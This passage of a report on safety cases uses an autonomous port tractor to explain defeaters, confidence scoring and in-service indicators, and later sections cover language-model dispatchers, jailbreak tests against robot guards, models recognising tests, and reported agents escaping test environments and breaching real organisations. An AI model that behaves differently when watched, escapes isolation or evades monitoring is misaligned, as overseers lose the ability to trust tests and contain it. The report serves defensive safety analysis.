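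Suppose the port claims that the tractor's brakes can stop it from 6 m/s within 6 m, and its evidence is a set of track tests. If a tractor took 8 m to stop from that speed, that would rebut the claim, and the port would change the tractor or the claim. If the speed sensor read too high during the tests, that would undermine the evidence, and the port would repeat the tests with a working sensor. If every test used an empty trailer, that would undercut the step from the tests to the claim, and the port would test full trailers.

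### Eliminative argumentation and Assurance 2.0

Eliminative argumentation builds a safety case out of defeaters. Charles Weinstock, John Goodenough and Ari Klein based it on Francis Bacon's 1620 proposal that scientists could establish a theory by refuting every reason why it might be false. An analyst who uses the method lists the ways in which the tractor could be unsafe and refutes each one, instead of collecting support for the claim that it is safe. If there is even one she can't refute, the case fails. If she refutes them all, she can infer that the tractor is safe only if the list is complete, and *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) warns that this inference needs its own justification.

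*Assurance 2.0* (2020) favours a positive argument that reviewers then attack by searching systematically for defeaters, which are doubts about any claim, piece of evidence or step in the argument. Investigating a doubt leads to one of three results. If the doubt is unfounded, the developer refutes it and keeps the reasoning on file. If it is justified, the developer has to change the argument and perhaps the system. If the remaining risk is small enough, the developer may openly accept it. Until the doubt is resolved, the part under attack counts as unsupported, and so does everything that rests on it, up to the top claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adopts the same rule for advanced AI systems and adds that developers should deal with the most significant defeaters first.

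Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate the method with a new electric light. An electrician argues that the light is fine because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all fine. A reviewer objects that all three might work today and fail next month. The electrician can reply that the bulb is a long-lasting LED, but has no reply about the switch or the wiring. The objection stays active, so the electrician has to extend the case to cover future failures.

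Their software treats each step as sound unless someone attaches a defeater to it. This saves work, but a case that nobody has examined looks the same as one that has passed a rigorous review. A regulator should therefore ask who searched for defeaters and for how long, as well as how many remain.

### Reviewing the backup guard's branch

The main claim in one branch of the tractor's case is that the backup guard stops the tractor before it reaches a person. Three smaller claims support it: the scanner detects anyone within the 10 m trigger distance, the logic then orders a stop, and the brakes halt the tractor in the remaining space. The port's evidence is 2,995 staged demands without a failure, a review of the guard's code and a set of brake tests. A reviewer might raise eight defeaters.

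| Target | Defeater | Evidence that would answer it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Someone steps out from between the stacks 3 m ahead | None at 6 m/s, because the tractor needs 9 m to stop | Sustained; the port lowers the speed beside the stacks and narrows the claim |
| Claim | The trailer swings into someone whom the forward scanner can't see | Tight turns with dummies beside the trailer | Sustained; the port adds side scanners |
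| Evidence | The brake tests used dry concrete and new brake pads | Wet tests with worn pads and a full trailer | Refuted for speeds up to 4.5 m/s in the wet |
| Evidence | Every dummy stood upright | Tests with dummies lying, sitting and crouching | Sustained; the port adds a scanner near the ground |
| Step | The scanner and the brakes each passed alone, but their delays may add up to more than 0.5 s | Timing from the dummy's appearance to the first braking | Refuted |
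| Step | The guard passed while it was on, but technicians may leave it off | A test that the tractor won't move with the guard off | Refuted |
| Step | The tests used one tractor, and the other 19 may have misaligned scanners | A target test on every tractor | Refuted |
| Step | The tests cover only the postures and objects that somebody thought of | Camera recordings, which can limit the doubt but not remove it | Open |

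The first defeater shows that the claim was false as written. Slowing to 2 m/s beside the stacks cuts the stopping distance to about 1.7 m, but the tractor would still hit someone who stepped out 1 m ahead. The port can claim only that the guard stops the tractor if a person comes into view beyond its stopping distance. Collisions with people who appear closer than that still injure people, so they need a separate claim and a share of the risk budget.

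Reviewers can also challenge the answers. The port's answer on wet concrete depends on a device that detects water and enforces the 4.5 m/s limit. If that device can fail unnoticed, the original defeater is active again. The port could make 4.5 m/s the normal limit and let the tractor exceed it only while the device indicates a dry surface. A stuck sensor might still indicate a dry surface in the rain, so technicians would have to test it regularly.

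Adding the side and ground-level scanners to fix the gaps changes the guard. The 2,995 staged demands were run on the old guard, so the port has to repeat them, which takes about 250 hours.

### The defeater that stays open

No test can show that the port has thought of every posture and object. Suppose the assessor puts the chance that the improved guard misses some unlisted kind of person at 1%. With the same figures as for people lying beside trailers (one encounter in 10,000, of which the tractor hits 5%), this doubt adds:

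0.01 × 0.1 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁹ serious collisions per hour

Bloomfield and colleagues let a developer accept a residual risk only with a written justification that it is tolerable. The residual risk here takes up half the target. If technicians test the guard every 1,000 hours, unnoticed hardware faults take up the other half, which leaves nothing for design faults. Testing every 500 hours would free 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour for design faults.

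The port also has to record the doubt in a form that someone can use in five years. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and finds that developers describe defeaters inconsistently and often don't record why they accepted or dismissed them. It proposes a standard card, which the port might fill in as follows.

| Field | Entry for the tractor |
|---|---|
| What | The guard may miss a kind of person or posture that nobody has tested |
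| Who and when | An outside reviewer, before approval of version 4 |
| Where | All lanes; affects the scanners and their noise filter |
| Why it matters | A miss could kill someone; estimated at 5 × 10⁻⁹ collisions per hour |
| Assumptions | The 1%, the one in 10,000 and the 5% are judgements, not measurements |
| How the port limits it | A scanner near the ground and a monthly review of fixed-camera recordings |
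| Reopen if | A camera records anyone in a posture that is not on the test list |

Gohar and colleagues tried the card on two systems but left user studies to later work, so nobody yet knows whether it helps reviewers find more gaps. The "reopen if" field is probably the most useful, because it turns an accepted doubt into a condition staff can watch for.

### How real safety cases have failed

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official Nimrod Review (2009) concluded that a careful one would have identified the danger, fuel leaking near a very hot pipe, and made the loss avoidable. The people who wrote and checked the case had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years. The contractor had left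 more than 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, yet the Ministry of Defence accepted the work. Gohar and Lutz (2024), in *CoDefeater*, cite the crash as an example of confirmation bias. If Assurance 2.0 had been in place and enforced, the open hazards alone would have left the top claim unsupported.

Smaller errors of reasoning are common enough to classify. In 2006, William Greenwell, John Knight and colleagues published a taxonomy of the fallacies they found in a survey of real safety arguments. It includes leaving out key evidence and generalising from an unrepresentative sample. The port made the second mistake when it tested only upright dummies.

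Expert reviewers don't reliably agree about defeaters either. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed two experts' ratings of defeaters that a language model had generated for a car's cruise control and for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own beams. The experts judged whether each defeater explained what the flaw was, where it lay and why it mattered. Rohlinger and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed share of matching ratings, *pₒ*, with the share expected by chance, *pₑ*:

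κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) ÷ (1 − *pₑ*)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. When the experts rated the cruise-control defeaters on why they mattered, they gave the same rating to 42 of 75, or 56%, slightly below the 57% expected by chance. That gives a kappa of −0.024, and the highest of the six values was only 0.442. The low figure is partly due to both experts giving most defeaters the top mark, which made chance agreement high, but a single reviewer's verdict is still weak evidence.

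Two reviewers who work separately can also give the port a rough estimate of how many defeaters both have missed. Suppose one finds 20 defeaters and the other finds 15, including ten of the first reviewer's 20. The second reviewer found half of the first one's list. If she found half of all defeaters, there are 30 in total. The two have found 25 between them, which leaves five. The true number missing is probably higher, because some gaps are hard for every reviewer to see, just as some demands are hard for every guard to handle.

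### Language models as reviewers

Gohar and Lutz took two safety cases, one for a CERN system and one for a small drone's battery, and asked GPT-3.5, a model several generations old, for defeaters to one claim at a time. Human analysts had already found 123 defeaters, most for the CERN system. The model fully matched more than half of these, partly matched more than a third and missed fewer than 15%, although it had no other information about the systems. It also produced five plausible new defeaters for the drone's battery, including repeated evasive flying to escape attacking birds.

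Some of the 17 defeaters that the model missed depended on knowledge it lacked about the systems. It also had trouble with defeaters that involved an unstated assumption, such as that the CERN system was monitoring the right signal. The port's most serious weakness was of this kind, because both teams had worked from a hazard list in which people only stood or walked. Newer models may do better, but any reviewer who reads a claim about "a person" has little reason to ask what the hazard list behind it left out.

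Gohar and Lutz mention redundant and far-fetched suggestions, such as defeaters about budget constraints, but they did not count them or measure false alarms. Viger (2025) gives the nearest figures in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*. Reviewers found that about 52% of 171 generated defeaters gave concrete information about what, where and why, and that about 5% were beyond repair. In a separate trial, eight practitioners added about 32% of the model's suggestions to their safety cases. The rest were not all false, since a sound objection may repeat one already on the list. The people and the model each found defeaters that the other had missed.

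Viger argues that a model's mistakes are fairly harmless here, because a false defeater creates needless doubt rather than false confidence. That is true of individual defeaters, but a manager who assumes the model's list is complete will still have false confidence. Graydon and Lehman (2025) of NASA investigated whether any science supported the enthusiasm for such tools in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*. Rohlinger and colleagues also report Graydon's objection that this kind of work redefines defeaters as hazards or failure conditions, which differ from flaws in logic. Searching for defeaters may therefore not replace a safety analysis.

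Rohlinger and colleagues also trained software to rate defeaters, using those on which the two experts had agreed. It reached an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 would mean no missed cases and no false matches for any rating. The software reproduces the experts' shared opinion, so it can make ratings more consistent but can't show that they are right.

### Putting a number on confidence

Researchers have proposed several ways to calculate how much confidence an argument deserves. In a Bayesian network, the probability of each claim depends on the claims beneath it, and the assessor supplies a probability for every combination. A claim with five subclaims, each true or false, needs 32 of them. Belief functions let her divide her confidence between "true", "false" and "don't know". Subjective logic makes a similar division and can derive it from counts. With *r* favourable observations and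 *s* unfavourable ones:

belief = *r* ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)

disbelief = *s* ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)

Twenty tests of the backup guard without a failure give a belief of 0.91 and an uncertainty of 0.09, while 2,995 give 0.9993 and 0.0007. The success rate is 100% in both cases, so the uncertainty value is useful because it reflects the number of tests.

Eliminative argumentation has its own score, the number of defeaters answered out of the number found. The port has answered seven out of eight. This score is not a probability, and it is easy to inflate. Raising and answering ten trivial defeaters would change it to 17 out of 18 without improving safety.

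In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) wrote that they knew of little evidence that any of these techniques would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually showed one example with a plausible answer instead of running an experiment or checking old safety cases against what happened later. Graydon and Holloway also constructed counterexamples. As an invented illustration, suppose a method averages confidence over ten hazards, and the port is 99% confident that it has controlled each of nine but has no confidence that it has controlled the tenth. The average is 89%, even though the tenth hazard may kill someone every year.

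Defenders of probability reply that a simpler rule avoids the counterexamples. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate the doubt about a claim by adding the doubts about everything directly beneath it. In the example, the uncontrolled hazard alone reduces confidence to zero. The rule does not require the doubts to be independent, but it can give low confidence in large cases. Fifty pieces of evidence with 99% confidence in each leave only 50% confidence in the top-level claim.

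Their other reply is to limit what the scores are used for. Once the argument has passed logical review, the scores help developers spread their effort evenly or decide how much assurance a less risky system needs. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) likewise treats probability as one of four perspectives on confidence, with logical soundness as another. This use is sensible, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because nobody has shown that cases with high scores lead to fewer accidents. The port's top claim allows 5% doubt. If five subclaims share it equally, each can have 1%, and an assessor who can't defend 1% for the scanner knows that subclaim needs more work, but she shouldn't report the total as a measurement.

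### Indicators in service

Approval rests on evidence from before the tractor entered service, and some of it will turn out to be wrong. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, therefore ties safety performance indicators to claims in the safety case. An indicator compares a measurement with a threshold, and if the measurement crosses it, the claim may be false. Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, distinguish indicators, which are meant to reveal signs against a claim, from evidence, which is meant to support it.

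Lagging indicators count outcomes such as crashes, while leading indicators count earlier signs of trouble, such as perception failures. The port's only lagging indicator for its top claim is a serious collision. The port expects one only once in a thousand years, so it depends almost entirely on leading indicators.

| Claim | Indicator | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner produces no more than one dangerous plan in 10,000 hours | Dangerous plans that the fixed cameras reveal | Four in a month | Stop all tractors running that version |
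| The guard brakes within 0.5 s | Delay logged at each guard stop | Any longer delay | Withdraw that tractor |
| The tests cover the people in the yard | Postures missing from the test list | One | Reopen the residual doubt |
| Serious collisions stay below 10⁻⁸ per hour | Serious collisions | One | Stop the fleet |

The threshold of four is a compromise between false alarms and missed increases. At the budgeted rate, the fleet would produce about 0.8 dangerous plans a month and reach four by chance in about one month in 95. If a new version produced them at ten times that rate, the indicator would have a 97% chance of detecting it in the first month. At twice the rate, the chance would be only about 9%, so the port should also check yearly totals.

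Wagner and Carlan would let a violation ground the whole fleet while engineers find the cause. Their employer, Edge Case Research, develops safety cases for the industry, but following this advice would cost its customers money. People soon stop checking an indicator if they haven't agreed how to respond to it.

An indicator can also update confidence in a claim while the system runs. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, tried this in a driving simulator with a neural network that detects traffic cones. In earlier tests, the network had found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.96 in its performance. The monitor took ten camera frames at a time and counted a violation whenever the network missed at least half of the nearby cones. Frames without violations slowly raised the belief. Violations also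 triggered an immediate penalty, which moved some belief to disbelief.

Two violations in ten frames give a disbelief of 2 ÷ 12, or one-sixth. If the penalty reduces the claim's belief by one-sixth, it falls from 0.96 to 0.80. Adding the ten frames to the earlier counts would have left it at 0.96. Herd and Heinemann chose the penalty because they want a prompt response more than an exact probability, so the port can use the result as an alarm but not in its risk budget. The method also assumes that successive groups of frames are independent, but one badly placed cone can cause violations in many groups in a row. The simulator also knew where every cone was, whereas in a real yard the port would need its fixed cameras to show whom the tractor had missed.

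### Which evidence lapses after an update

A software update can invalidate evidence about parts of the system whose code did not change. Wagner and Carlan recommend linking each claim to the files and test results that support it, so that a change to any of them flags the claims at risk. The port can treat evidence as invalid if the update affects anything the evidence depended on.

| Change | Evidence that lapses | Evidence that may stand |
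|---|---|---|
| Retrained planner | Rate of dangerous plans, action guard's pfd, mix of demands used to test the backup guard | Backup guard's code review and brake tests |
| New scanner software | Detection and timing tests, staged demands on the backup guard | Brake tests |
| New type of brake pad | Stopping distances, braking model in the simulator and results that used it | Scanner detection tests |
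| New footpath through the yard | Encounter rate, simulated behaviour of people | Code review and brake tests |

Each entry in the last column is a claim that needs a reason. A retrained planner that brakes later might wear out the pads sooner, and the old brake tests would then be too optimistic. The port should also be wary of calling a retraining small. In conventional code, a reviewer can often trace what one changed line affects, but a few hours of further training can alter a network's behaviour in situations nobody meant to change.

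Viger points out that a safety case can contain thousands of connected statements, so manually finding those affected by a change is slow and error-prone. In his early tests, language models did this well for tightly limited changes, such as replacing every instance of one standard argument with another. Tests on a wider range of updates were still under way.

### Approval, public roads and staged release

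Continuous monitoring can also become an excuse for approving a system too early. In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) criticises EU Regulation 2022/1426 on similar grounds. He argues that the regulation deals with opaque driving systems by limiting where they may drive, testing their overall behaviour in scenarios, and relying on road tests and surveillance after sale. In his view, approval therefore never resolves the uncertainty, the boundary between testing and normal use disappears, and members of the public become subjects of an endless experiment.

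He is right that approval leaves uncertainty, because supporting a target like the port's with a clean record would take 300 million hours of driving, which no developer can do before release. Wagner and Carlan accept this and would allow deployment based on validation, rigorous engineering, feedback from operation and a good safety culture. They also warn developers against setting low initial standards and relying on later updates to fix the faults. But their approach doesn't address Eriksson's point that a pedestrian who crosses in front of a driverless car, unlike its passenger, hasn't chosen to take the risk.

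Staged release exposes fewer people while the uncertainty is greatest. Suppose the assessor's 5% doubt proves justified and the true rate of serious collisions is 10⁻⁵ per hour. All 20 tractors would cause about one serious collision a year. Two tractors working for three months would drive 2,500 hours in total and cause 0.025 serious collisions on average. Staged release also suits the bootstrapping that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, in which a clean record from one stage of operation supports the next, larger stage.

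How much the port learns in those three months depends on which layer is at fault. If the planner produces dangerous plans a thousand times as often as budgeted, the cameras would record about 250 of them, and the port could end the trial on the first day. If the planner is fine but the backup guard never works, the collision rate is 10⁻⁵ per hour, the same as in the first case, but the trial would almost certainly not reveal the fault because the guard would face only 0.025 demands on average. The port should therefore finish the guard's staged tests before any tractor shares the yard with people, and use the trial mainly to learn about the planner and the people it meets.

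## Planners built on general-purpose language models

So far the tractor's planner has only chosen where to drive. Suppose the port adds a dispatcher, a general-purpose language model that reads requests such as "clear lane 3 before the ship arrives". It sends driving orders to the tractors and uses the port's software to book cranes and schedule repairs. Every driving order still passes through the tractor's planner and both guards, but they protect people only from collisions, and the dispatcher can do harm in other ways.

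### What changes with a language model

The fence limits where the tractors can go, but nothing similar limits what people can ask the dispatcher to do. The port can estimate from recordings how often someone steps out from between the stacks, but it can't estimate how often someone will make a request that nobody has made before, so it can't weight its tests by how often each situation occurs. More kinds of harm are also possible. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that when AI takes over work that needs language and judgement, its failures can damage people's wellbeing and relationships as well as injure them.

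Hazards also depend on the task. Parking a trailer beside a building is routine, but it is dangerous if the trailer blocks a fire exit while people are inside. The backup guard would not prevent this, because the tractor doesn't hit anything. A dishonest request, such as an order to take a container to the wrong gate, might also break no safety rule. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) therefore proposes checking each of a robot's actions against a digitally signed mission that the language model can't alter. Its tests don't credit the guard when the planner refuses a bad request, because the guard never had to act.

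Stopping the dispatcher may not undo what it has done. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026), which surveys 52 incidents involving AI agents and language models, mentions an Amazon software agent that tried to "delete and recreate" a computing environment before a 13-hour disruption. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, not AI. Stopping an agent after it deletes a system but before it recreates it leaves users without that system, which may be worse than letting the agent finish.

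For a software agent, a safe state is therefore one from which staff can restore what they need. The port could delay every deletion by 24 hours so that a supervisor can cancel it, and it could require a person's approval for any irreversible action, such as releasing a container to a lorry driver. It would also have to test that its backups work.

### Checking a plan against formal rules

Some guards for language-model robots check the whole plan before the robot moves. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes one called RoboGuard. Its designer writes a few general rules in plain English, such as not to harm anyone. As the robot works, it builds a map of places, objects and the routes between them. A second language model, which is not given the user's request, translates the rules and the map into exact constraints on the robot's actions.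 Conventional software then checks the plan against the constraints.

The constraints are in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. If the map showed a mechanic in the crane lane, the second model might write:

G ¬goto(crane_lane)

Here G means "always" and ¬ means "not", so the tractor must never go to the crane lane. The software turns the formula into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them, and feeds it the plan one action at a time. "Go to lane 1" leaves the automaton in an accepting state, but "go to the crane lane" moves it to a rejecting one. If the automaton ends in an accepting state, the robot carries out the plan. Otherwise RoboGuard replaces the plan with behaviour that satisfies the constraints.

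Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the result always satisfies the constraints, whatever the planner proposed. They don't prove that the constraints are right. The constraints depend on the designer's rules, the map and the second model's translation, none of which RoboGuard checks. Like the tractor's action guard, RoboGuard can't protect someone who is missing from the map. In one experiment, the researchers told a real robot to find a person and collide with them. RoboGuard let the robot explore at first, because the map contained nobody, and added a constraint once the robot had found someone. That may be soon enough for a slow robot, but not for a tractor moving at 6 m/s.

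### How well the guards work

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard with jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model do things it would normally refuse. They wrote ten versions of each of seven harmful requests, such as blocking an emergency exit, and tried them in three kinds of simulated surroundings. The strongest attack prepared without access to the guard succeeded 92.3% of the time against the planner alone and 2.3% with RoboGuard. When the attacker could see the guard's internal state, the success rate rose to 5.2%. RoboGuard didn't interfere with any of ten safe tasks. It also stopped all 35 jailbreaks on a real robot, although the true miss rate there could still be as high as 8%, at 95% confidence.

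Two later papers tested RoboGuard on other tasks. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) repeated the original kind of attack and added long instructions, most of which mix safe and harmful steps. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on household dangers such as fire, electric shock and poisoning.

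| Test of RoboGuard | Harm without the guard | Harm with the guard | Share of harm remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ravichandran and colleagues, simulation | 92.3% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| Taheri and colleagues, original kind of attack | 98.6% | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| Taheri and colleagues, long instructions | 100% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| Wang and colleagues, household dangers | 47.7% | 23.9% | 50% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because Taheri and colleagues counted harmful plans while Wang and colleagues counted harmful results in the simulator. Even so, the share of harm remaining varies by a factor of 20, so a miss rate measured on one set of tasks is weak evidence about the miss rate on another.

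Taheri and colleagues traced every harmful plan that passed RoboGuard in their experiments to a wrong constraint. In one case, the instruction was to leave an oven running with its door open. The second model should have forbidden this, but it instead wrote a constraint against turning the oven off, which the software then enforced correctly.

RuleGraph, the paper's own guard, splits an instruction into parts and rejects the harmful ones. It makes a separate plan for each safety rule, checks each plan, and merges them step by step until one plan satisfies every rule. The model that judges the plans doesn't see the planner's explanation of why a plan is safe, so a persuasive but wrong explanation can't affect the result. On the 97 long instructions, RuleGraph let no attacks through and handled 83.5% of the instructions correctly, compared with 16.5% for RoboGuard. This is a large gain in usefulness,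 but the evidence on safety is weaker, since no failures in 97 attempts is still consistent with a true failure rate of 3%. Language models also do most of RuleGraph's checking, and they may make the same mistakes as the planner.

Wang and colleagues compared six guards on 300 harmful and 300 safe instructions, using five kinds of attack. The table gives some of their results for a planner based on GPT-4o.

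| Guard | Attacks that caused harm | Safe instructions blocked | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | None | 64.8% |
| AgentSpec, which checks each action against fixed rules | 35.6% | 3.4% | 63.8% |
| Llama Guard, checking the plan and a camera image | 34.1% | 11.7% | 57.9% |
| Llama Guard, checking the plan only | 21.2% | 21.7% | 53.0% |
| EMBGuard, checking the plan only | 19.6% | 31.1% | 45.8% |
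| RoboSafe, which uses a language model to check each action | 5.8% | 91.0% | 11.3% |

In the table, the guards that prevent more harm also block more safe work. RoboSafe has the best safety figure largely because it stops nearly everything, and staff would soon switch off a dispatcher guard that did this. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) also found that language models used as gatekeepers rejected every unsafe task but blocked too many safe ones. Adding a camera image made Llama Guard worse at stopping attacks. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary household scenery may have made dangerous requests look harmless.

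These guards are also slow. RoboGuard added an average of 7.6 seconds per task, and a tractor at full speed would travel about 46 m in that time. The port could use such a guard to check the dispatcher's orders before a tractor sets off, but could not use it to replace the backup guard.

The port also cannot enter these miss rates in its risk budget, because the budget assumes that demands arise by chance, whereas an attacker chooses them. If a guard misses 5% of attacks, someone who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success, and can then repeat any attack that worked.

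### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Simulation is useful evidence only if the planner behaves in the simulator as it would in service. Suppose the dispatcher gives a dangerous order in one task in 1,000, but recognises nine out of ten tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those. The port would then see about one dangerous order per 10,000 tests, however many it ran. If it ran 2,995 tests without a failure, only about 300 would reveal how the dispatcher behaves in service. Those 300 could support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1%, but not that it is below one in 1,000.

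Language models can often tell tests from real use when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models which of 746 records of conversations and computer tasks came from tests and which came from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of the three closed-source developers did best.

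Li and colleagues measured only whether models recognise a test when asked, not whether they notice one unprompted and act differently. They treat their result as an upper limit on what models would notice by themselves. This limit depends on the models answering honestly, which nobody has checked.

There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained an experimental version of OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions such as secretly breaking rules. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) notes that the training also made models more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may have come from recognising the tests. When the researchers added or removed passages in a model's written reasoning that showed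 awareness of being tested, the rate of covert actions changed. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites later work in which the same kind of change had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The effect of recognition therefore probably varies between models and tests.

Counting how often a model mentions being tested doesn't show how often it recognises a test. Li and colleagues report that such mentions rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while *The Evaluation Differential* gives roughly 9% for the later Claude Opus 4.7 in one evaluation. The lower figure might mean that the newer model recognised fewer tests, mentioned them less often, or was given different tests. A tester who discarded every run with such a mention could still keep many in which the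 model recognised the test without saying so. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

The tractor's backup guard doesn't have this problem, because its braking rule works the same way on a test track as in the yard. Its 2,995 staged demands therefore still count as evidence. This is a further reason to rest the safety case on the guard, provided the guard doesn't contain a language model.

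Tests can also miss failures that have nothing to do with recognition. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff access to a model built for long tasks. They found kinds of failure that earlier evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited use. The port could likewise begin by letting the dispatcher only suggest orders for staff to approve.

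### Isolation needs its own evidence

Testers put a software agent in an isolated copy of its surroundings so that its mistakes can't affect anyone. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that this isolation had failed. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reported that three of the company's models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. The evaluations, which were meant to measure risk, caused harm because the test environments had live connections to the outside world.

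In the same month, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) compares both cases with one at Google, in which Gemini reportedly stopped after gaining unauthorised access. OpenAI's agents found a way through the boundary, while in the other two cases the environment reportedly supplied the route. The paper concludes that developers must demonstrate the safety of the whole system that runs the agent, before, during and after each run. Models have also sometimes evaded monitoring.

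The port's safety case would therefore need a claim that no order from a test of the dispatcher can reach a real tractor or crane. A reviewer might object that someone has left a working password in the test copy. To answer this, engineers could remove every live password, block the connection at the network, and send a harmless order before each run to check that it doesn't appear in the real yard's logs.

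Isolation matters more for adversarial tests because they are designed to produce many dangerous orders. Suppose a nightly test produces 1,000, and the isolation fails on one night in 1,000. On average, one dangerous order a night would reach the real yard, or 365 a year. The port's budget for the whole fleet is only ten dangerous plans a year.

### Safety cases for frontier models

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, can pose risks before anyone deploys them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It accepts that matching the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power will be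 hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the proposed safeguards. Developers would track whether models recognise tests, set thresholds that block further progress, and keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions. A monitor would alert staff and automatically pause a run that looked dangerous. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model. A developer that adopted every safeguard would still have to state what risk is acceptable and show that the safeguards achieve it.

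*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) starts from the whole system instead of the model. The University of York team wants the argument to be balanced, integrated and grounded (BIG). A balanced argument weighs safety against other values such as privacy and fairness. An integrated one connects technical claims to social and ethical ones, and a grounded one uses established safety practice, such as starting from hazards and matching effort to risk.

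The BIG argument has four parts, which the port could fill in as follows.

| Part | What it covers | Example for the port |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Trade-offs between safety and other values | Fixed cameras help to find missed pedestrians but also record staff at work |
| System safety | Hazards and controls in the place where the AI works | The backup guard, delayed deletions and human approval |
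| Purpose-specific model | Data, requirements and tests for a model with one job | The tractor's pedestrian detection |
| General-purpose model | Capabilities, safeguards, evaluations and outside audits | The dispatcher's language model |

Habli and colleagues observe that most work on frontier safety cases considers the model separately from any particular use. The port needs evidence about both the model and its use at the port. Only the developer can examine the model's training, but only the port knows that a certain door is a fire exit. If the developer updates the model, the port may have to repeat tests of its own system even though it has changed nothing. The BIG argument includes each of these claims but doesn't strengthen the evidence for them. Habli and colleagues also acknowledge the criticism that little robust evidence shows safety cases work as a form of regulation. *Clear,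 Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about frontier safety cases as still at an early stage.

### Can anyone assure a general-purpose model?

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that conventional assurance depends on near-complete understanding of a critical system, which is infeasible for AI. A general-purpose model makes this problem worse because its hazards change with each task. Good test results don't replace that understanding, particularly if the model may recognise the tests.

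The best reply is that engineers need this understanding only of the parts that the safety claim depends on. They don't have to know why the dispatcher sent a tractor to the crane lane if a simple guard will stop the tractor before it hits anyone. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to guard AI for the same reason, and they would let the first guards use some AI if the last one is conventionally engineered. The system-safety part of the BIG argument can include such guards.

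The reply largely works for the tractor, although the dispatcher can still use up the risk budget. If it sent tractors into crowded lanes so often that they met ten times as many people per hour, the expected collision rate would rise about tenfold, to 10⁻⁷ per hour. The port would have to limit those orders with conventional software. The reply is weaker where no simple guard can recognise the harm. A program can block all deletions, but it can't easily tell whether a repair schedule will leave a crane unsafe.

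It is also weaker for frontier training, where the main conventional barrier is isolation. A capable agent may look for ways out of its test environment, whereas a tractor's planner doesn't look for faults in its brakes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says the Hugging Face incident showed why the company shouldn't rely on isolation alone. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break the isolation. If they fail, that is good evidence that the isolation has no weaknesses they can find, but weaker evidence that it would contain a more capable successor.

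OpenAI says in the same post that it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. It has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards. The reviews may go to an internal advisory group, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but neither body is fully outside the organisation that writes the safety cases.

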